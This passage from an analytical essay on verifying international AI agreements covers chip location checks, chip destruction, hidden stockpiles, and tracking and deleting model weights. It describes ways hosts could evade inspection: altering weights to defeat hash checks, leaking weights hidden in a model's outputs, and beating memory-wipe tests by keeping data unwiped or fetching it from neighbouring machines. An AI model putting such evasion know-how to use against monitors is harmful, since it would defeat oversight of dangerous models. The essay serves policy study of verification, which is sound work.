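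*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. A ping-based check times a signal between the chip and trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up suspicious cases.

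Under the version of the act that a House committee passed in March, the government would have a year to impose the requirement, and "periodic" audits would be one way to meet it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because a host that knows the date can move things beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but Baker's scheme relies on the same principle.

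An exporting country could use these checks to learn roughly where its chips are. The checks would not show what the chips are doing, and the act covers only chips that are abroad and subject to American law. A treaty between rivals would require each side to accept checks on its own territory.

### Destroying a chip in plain view

Destroying a chip is easier to verify than dismantling a warhead. A warhead's chain of custody breaks at Step 8, when technicians take it apart out of inspectors' sight. Most of what the host wants to protect on a chip is data, which the host can erase first, although proving the erasure is a separate problem. The chip itself is usually a commercial product that a rival could buy and examine. Inspectors could therefore match its identifier to the register, watch it go into a shredder or furnace, and look at what comes out, all without an information barrier. A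 chip that a company designed for its own use and never sold might be an exception.

Chips are also easier to authenticate than warheads. Inspectors could take apart a few chips chosen at random from a batch awaiting destruction, which no host would allow with a warhead. They would only have to confirm that the chips were the declared model. That is much simpler than checking a chip's billions of transistors for a hidden flaw, the problem that makes measuring equipment so hard to trust.

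Baker would have inspectors present when chips are destroyed, with unattended cameras as a second check in case the host falsely reports melting its chips. Under Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction, and the host may not salvage or resell parts without permission. The draft leaves the method of destruction to an unwritten annex, which would have to specify how thoroughly to break up a chip and whether its memory must also be destroyed.

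Baker also suggests holding chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete, as an alternative to prompt destruction. This would make little sense for plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years, but AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years. However, chips become obsolete largely because better ones replace them, and the draft agreement would restrict research into better chips and allow limits on production. Old chips would therefore keep their value for longer, making storage a weaker substitute for destruction.

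Scher and colleagues would rather monitor most working chips than destroy them, so that people can keep using existing AI services. They accept that destroying the world's stock would delay anyone who broke the agreement, who would first have to build a chip industry, a slow and conspicuous process. But they doubt that the extra delay would justify destroying the chips if monitoring works.

### Missiles as a precedent

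The INF Treaty is a closer precedent for destroying chips than warhead dismantlement is, because its inspectors dealt with missiles and did not have to verify a secret warhead design.

| | Warhead | INF missile | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors watch its destruction? | No | Yes | Yes, after the host erases the data |
| How many are there? | Thousands | Over 2,600 eliminated | Millions |
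| Does it lose value with age? | Its plutonium does not | Slowly | Within a few years |
| Is it in commercial use? | No | No | Yes |

The treaty's record on declared items is encouraging. Baker quotes an American intelligence chief as saying that the two countries together eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. The serious violation came later, when Russia developed a new missile that the treaty banned. The United States accused Russia about five years after development began, though Baker argues that this was before Russia had gained a substantial advantage. Destroying the declared missiles did not prevent Russia from making others, which is why both AI proposals also monitor factories.

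The missile comparison fails because there are many more chips than missiles, and chips have commercial uses. Companies need their chips every day, and an inspection that shuts down a data centre costs them money. Civil nuclear power is a better comparison because its reactors and fuel also have legitimate uses, and IAEA inspectors regularly check them. Baker estimates from very approximate inputs that inspecting AI chips would cost about three times as large a share of world economic output as the IAEA's inspections do.

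### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors who sample chips from the register cannot find chips that are not on it. If a host declares 10 million chips and hides another 100,000, inspectors could find all 10 million in place and learn nothing about the hidden ones. This is the initialization problem applied to a whole stockpile instead of one object.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the starting stock of AI chips. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but researchers can only guess what share of the smuggling has been detected. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. China could declare all of these chips if it joined an agreement, but other countries could not use sales and export records to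 check that the declaration was complete.

The nuclear record suggests that hidden stocks are a greater danger than diversion from monitored facilities. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. The IAEA investigated secret sites in four states, in three of them mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. Uranium enrichment releases particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, but Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

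An undeclared data centre needs electricity, cooling and equipment, which intelligence agencies could look for. Police could question technicians and distributors, and inspectors could demand access to suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 H100s to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy. They say it is unclear how hard clusters of 1,000 would be to find, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult. The uncertainty about clusters of 1,000 matters because that many H100s are enough for a prohibited training run.

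The problem of hidden chips should shrink over time, because once inspectors monitor the factories, a host cannot easily replace those chips as they fail or become outdated. This protection would be weakest in the first few years, when the hidden chips are still new.

### How much doubt to accept

Even a good search leaves some doubt. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

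Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, draws three warnings from this history for an agreement on training runs. Evidence of compliance also tends to expose secrets. Better analysis can make this worse, because a rival could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring data, or store them for more capable AI systems to study later. Political opponents can treat any remaining doubt as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. These problems reinforce one another, because a host that fears spying restricts access, which creates doubt and leads to demands for more access.

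The register in Article V would be exposed to this cycle. Every 90 days, it would show rivals where a country's computing power is and how its chips are connected. Baker replies that states have accepted similar disclosures before, including the locations of American and Soviet nuclear weapon bases. That is a fair answer about locations, but not about what a rival could infer from years of detailed records. The 90 per cent in the sampling formula is also a political choice, and an opponent could always ask for 99 per cent.

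Daley writes that "we will not prove the negative," but he still wants governments to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, and to test the monitoring methods jointly before negotiating positions become fixed. He considers it defensible to monitor computing power for now, because a large training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, all of which leave evidence before the model is finished. Computing power used in training will not remain a good proxy for a model's abilities, since models can gain abilities from extra computation while in use. A register of chips would handle this better than a training limit, because it covers chips regardless of what they are used for.

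### Whether AI can be counted

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, computing time, model weights and engineering talent are not suited to inspections or ceilings, and China would cheat while the United States complied. They say that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing the category-error argument.

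The argument is a strong objection to using chip counts to measure what a country's AI can do, because inspectors would need separate checks on the computations and no register would cover talent or ideas. It is a weaker objection to counting the chips themselves, which are physical objects from a small number of factories. Their civilian uses do not rule out inspection either, since civilian nuclear power is inspected under safeguards.

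Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States deny hardware to its adversaries through strict export controls, including on "the chips already in the wild". This avoids relying on China's cooperation or honesty, which is an advantage over a treaty. But officials enforcing those controls would still have to find out where the chips had gone.

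## Tracking and deleting model weights

Dodge and Hochberg's objection that AI is unsuited to inspection has more force for model weights than for chips. A chip is in one place at a time, but a host can copy a file of weights and keep both versions. The argument that custody fails for weights runs as follows:

1. A chain of custody follows one particular object.
2. Model weights are information, and any large enough storage device can hold them.
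3. A perfect copy may therefore exist somewhere the inspectors have never been.
4. So proof that the host erased one copy does not prove that the model is gone.

Copying model weights takes little time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, which is the size of a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second would move that terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes.

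Inspectors can check for diverted plutonium by comparing what a plant produced with what remains. The same check would not reveal that someone had copied model weights, because copying a file leaves the original complete.

The weakest premise is that a copy of the weights may exist elsewhere. A copy could exist only if someone had the chance to make one, and a host might be able to show that nobody did. But inspectors would first need a way to recognise the model.

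### Recognising a model

Exact copies of model weights are easier to identify than warheads because inspectors can compare a file's hash with the one the host declared. They don't need a noisy measurement, an agreed threshold or a secret template.

However, a hash identifies a file, and the same model can exist as many different files. Changing a single weight slightly produces a different hash but leaves the model working as well as before. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, lists changes that a thief might make to disguise a stolen model, such as training it a little further, storing its weights at lower precision or removing some of them. A host could alter a copy in the same ways, then delete the declared file in front of inspectors. A search for the original hash would not find the altered copy.

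Inspectors would have to compare the models themselves to recognise an altered copy. The method in *Membership is Ownership* gives the verifier full access to both models and to a set of unrelated public ones. A sealed room like Cankaya's might allow this without exposing the weights. But once the host has deleted the original, inspectors have nothing to compare a suspicious model with unless someone keeps a reference copy under guard, which means the model still exists. Without that copy, inspectors would have to use a cruder test, such as comparing the suspicious model's answers with answers recorded from the original.

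### Custody from the start of training

A host that wanted to show that no copy had escaped would have to start tracking early, because ordinary training produces many copies. Barnett writes that developers usually train a leading model with many instances of its weights on different hardware, and save many checkpoints (snapshots of the weights at different stages). A company that sells access to the finished model may then copy it to several data centres.

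The custody record would have to cover every checkpoint, backup and working copy, every data link out of the building, and every person and storage device that leaves. Part of this record would come from a rule Cankaya suggests, which would require developers to commit hashes of all checkpoints, and of the training data used between them, to an independent body. The hashes would identify the files a developer had declared but would not prove that no others existed.

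*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) has the harder goal of letting an operator prove that no undeclared computations ran on a cluster. According to Cankaya, a monitored zone can be as small as a few hundred chips when they are running a finished model, but during training it might have to include the whole cluster unless inspectors also monitor the much faster links inside it.

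A model that serves customers has to send data out, so a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in its answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check on that traffic. A language model's word choices are partly random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, so a separate server can rerun a request and see whether the declared model would have given the same answer. Hidden data would change the answer. Because small rounding differences between runs can change it too, the check has to tolerate some mismatch, which an attacker could still use to leak data. For a 1-terabyte model sending out about a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that the check would increase the time needed to copy the weights covertly from about one day to more than 200.

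They point out that a stolen model may have lost its value by the time a slow leak is complete. That reasoning suits a company protecting a product, but an agreement would need to cover a dangerous model for as long as it stayed dangerous. By the same arithmetic, a service with ten times the traffic could leak the model in about 20 days. The check also covers only the model's answers, so inspectors would still need to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

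Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs kept throughout training would be enough to rule out secret copies of the weights. An attacker might recover the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off, and this would be much easier for the developer, who owns the hardware, than for an outsider. Cankaya's design would counter some of these attempts by continuously monitoring who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. This would make secret copying harder but not impossible.

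Inspectors who arrive after training ends cannot build such a record, because they have only the host's own logs, which the host could have edited. A hash committed at that point shows that a file exists then, but not what had already left the building.

Gaps in the custody record for model weights are just as hard to repair. When a camera failed for a few minutes in the 2022 NuDiVe exercise, inspectors could in principle have gone back and searched for missing plutonium. But if monitoring of a data centre failed for 13 minutes, no later search could show that the weights had not left. Chain of custody could therefore work for future models, but not for those already trained without outside monitoring.

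### Proving that a memory is empty

Suppose the inspectors do know every machine that holds the weights. They still have to confirm that the host has erased them, and they cannot simply ask the host's computer, because the host controls its answers. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, offered a solution for sensors and other small devices that might contain malicious software. The procedure ignores the old contents and fills the memory with something else:

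1. The inspector's computer sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory.
2. The device writes the data over everything it holds.
3. The device sends the data back, and the inspector's computer checks that nothing is missing.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room left for its old contents. Perito and Tsudik showed that this holds however much computing power a cheater has, as long as the inspector knows the size of the memory, nobody has altered the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. The device also needs a small read-only memory for the program that receives and returns the data.

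Sending everything in both directions is slow, so they also proposed a version in which the device returns only a short checksum. The key for calculating the checksum arrives with the last of the data, so the device cannot start the calculation early and discard data along the way. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, call that version's security proof informal. They tested seven erasure protocols on three small devices and found them feasible, though slow devices could take several seconds. The largest device had 440 kilobytes of memory, and a terabyte is more than two million times that.

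Gil-Pons and colleagues also warn that these protocols are not meant to stop advanced forensic techniques from recovering overwritten data. That matters little for removing malware, but a state might well try to recover a valuable model. Inspectors could avoid the problem by watching the host shred its drives, as they would with chips.

The ban on outside help is difficult to enforce in a data centre, where fast links connect every machine to its neighbours. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) notes that a device can easily defeat the test if it can pass the work to another device. The paper presents protocols that remain secure even when the device has outside help. They rely on timing, because an answer from elsewhere takes longer to arrive.

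### The memory-wipe tests

The engineering company Amodo Design has tried one of these methods on AI hardware. samdorey explains in *Memory Wipes* that streaming 500 terabytes of random data into a rack of machines would take two to three hours, so each machine generates its own filler data from a short key. Each number in the data depends on earlier ones. The inspector then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and sets a time limit for the response.

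The time limit for answering must be too short for the machine to recalculate a number it didn't store. In the calculation for the main processor's memory, the limit is one millisecond, enough for about 40,900 steps. Recalculating a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps, so a machine that had kept old data in place of that number would answer too late.

On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, the method overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory, and all of an attached drive. Based on tests on Nvidia H200 chips, overwriting the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take an estimated 43 minutes. Drives are much slower. One drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160, and at that rate, overwriting the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

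These times are short enough for an inspection, but the test has weaknesses when applied to weights. The host must wipe every machine at once, or it could move the model from one machine to the next ahead of the inspectors. A millisecond is also long enough for a machine to fetch a missing number from its neighbour, which Cankaya estimates takes one or two microseconds. Inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from one another or time the replies far more precisely. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's working memory from another's.

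Part of the memory also has to stay unwiped to keep the machine running. samdorey thinks this could be less than a gigabyte, about a thousandth of a 1-terabyte model. But a copy of the whole model could be hidden across a thousand machines with a gigabyte left unwiped on each. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

### The missing procedure

Even a perfect wipe shows only that certain machines no longer hold the weights. Amodo developed its test to help check whether a host has declared all its computations, and Cankaya treats memory tests as an optional addition for the same purpose. Neither sets out a full procedure for verifiably deleting a model, and Barnett calls such deletion "an unsolved problem".

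The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires certified destruction for chips, but Articles I to XIII contain no equivalent for weights. A country that discovers a training run above the legal limit must report and stop it, but the draft does not specify what should happen to the partly trained model. The coalition's technical body could also ask for checkpoints from the training runs it monitors, which would create extra copies of the weights.

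A full procedure for tracking and deleting model weights would have to keep a custody record from the start of training, wipe every machine on that record at the same time, and then keep searching for altered copies. Each of these steps exists only as a proposal or an early test.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists an alternative to deleting weights called knowledge unlearning, in which a developer removes a dangerous ability from a model and keeps its other abilities. Inspectors could check this partly by rerunning some of the host's computations. The paper estimates that the technique is one to five years away and calls current methods insufficient. Unlearning would also leave any copy made beforehand unchanged.

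Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models. If a developer trains one anyway, governments should at least monitor how the developer uses its chips and watch for weights leaving, although a copy might have left before the monitoring began.

### Weights that anyone can download

Many developers publish their weights, after which the chain of custody cannot be restored. Barnett thinks that if a developer had shared a model with only a few people, the authorities might stop it spreading further, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, deleting every copy is no longer realistic.

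Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already trained with more computation than their draft agreement would allow, and many of these have public weights. They say it is not feasible to prevent people from using those models, so the draft restricts further training instead. Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to modify an existing model, a tenth of the limit for training a new one.

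That cap would be harder to enforce than the draft suggests. By the draft's figures, 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, would reach the cap in about 73 days, and inspectors would have no direct way of knowing if the owner then exceeded it. The cap would still prevent modifications that need a large data centre.

### Knowledge that survives dismantlement

Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem, because a state that dismantles a warhead keeps the drawings and the people who know how to build another. Inspectors do not try to erase that knowledge, and much of their procedure exists to protect it. Governments have tried to limit its spread in other ways. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that made nuclear weapons information secret by default, and an international centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

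Physical controls on nuclear weapons apply mainly to plutonium and enriched uranium, since nobody can build a bomb from a design alone. Chips have the same role in the draft agreement. People may know how to train a powerful model, but they cannot do it without many chips, which inspectors can look for.

The comparison holds for training methods but is weaker for weights. Someone with a warhead design still has to obtain fissile material and build the weapon, whereas someone with the weights has a finished model and only needs chips to run it. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. A cluster of 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 1-terabyte model, so inspectors trying to control a hidden copy by monitoring chips would have to find clusters that small. A copy running on 16 chips could do far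 less work than one running in a large data centre, so monitoring the large sites would still limit what its owner could do with it.
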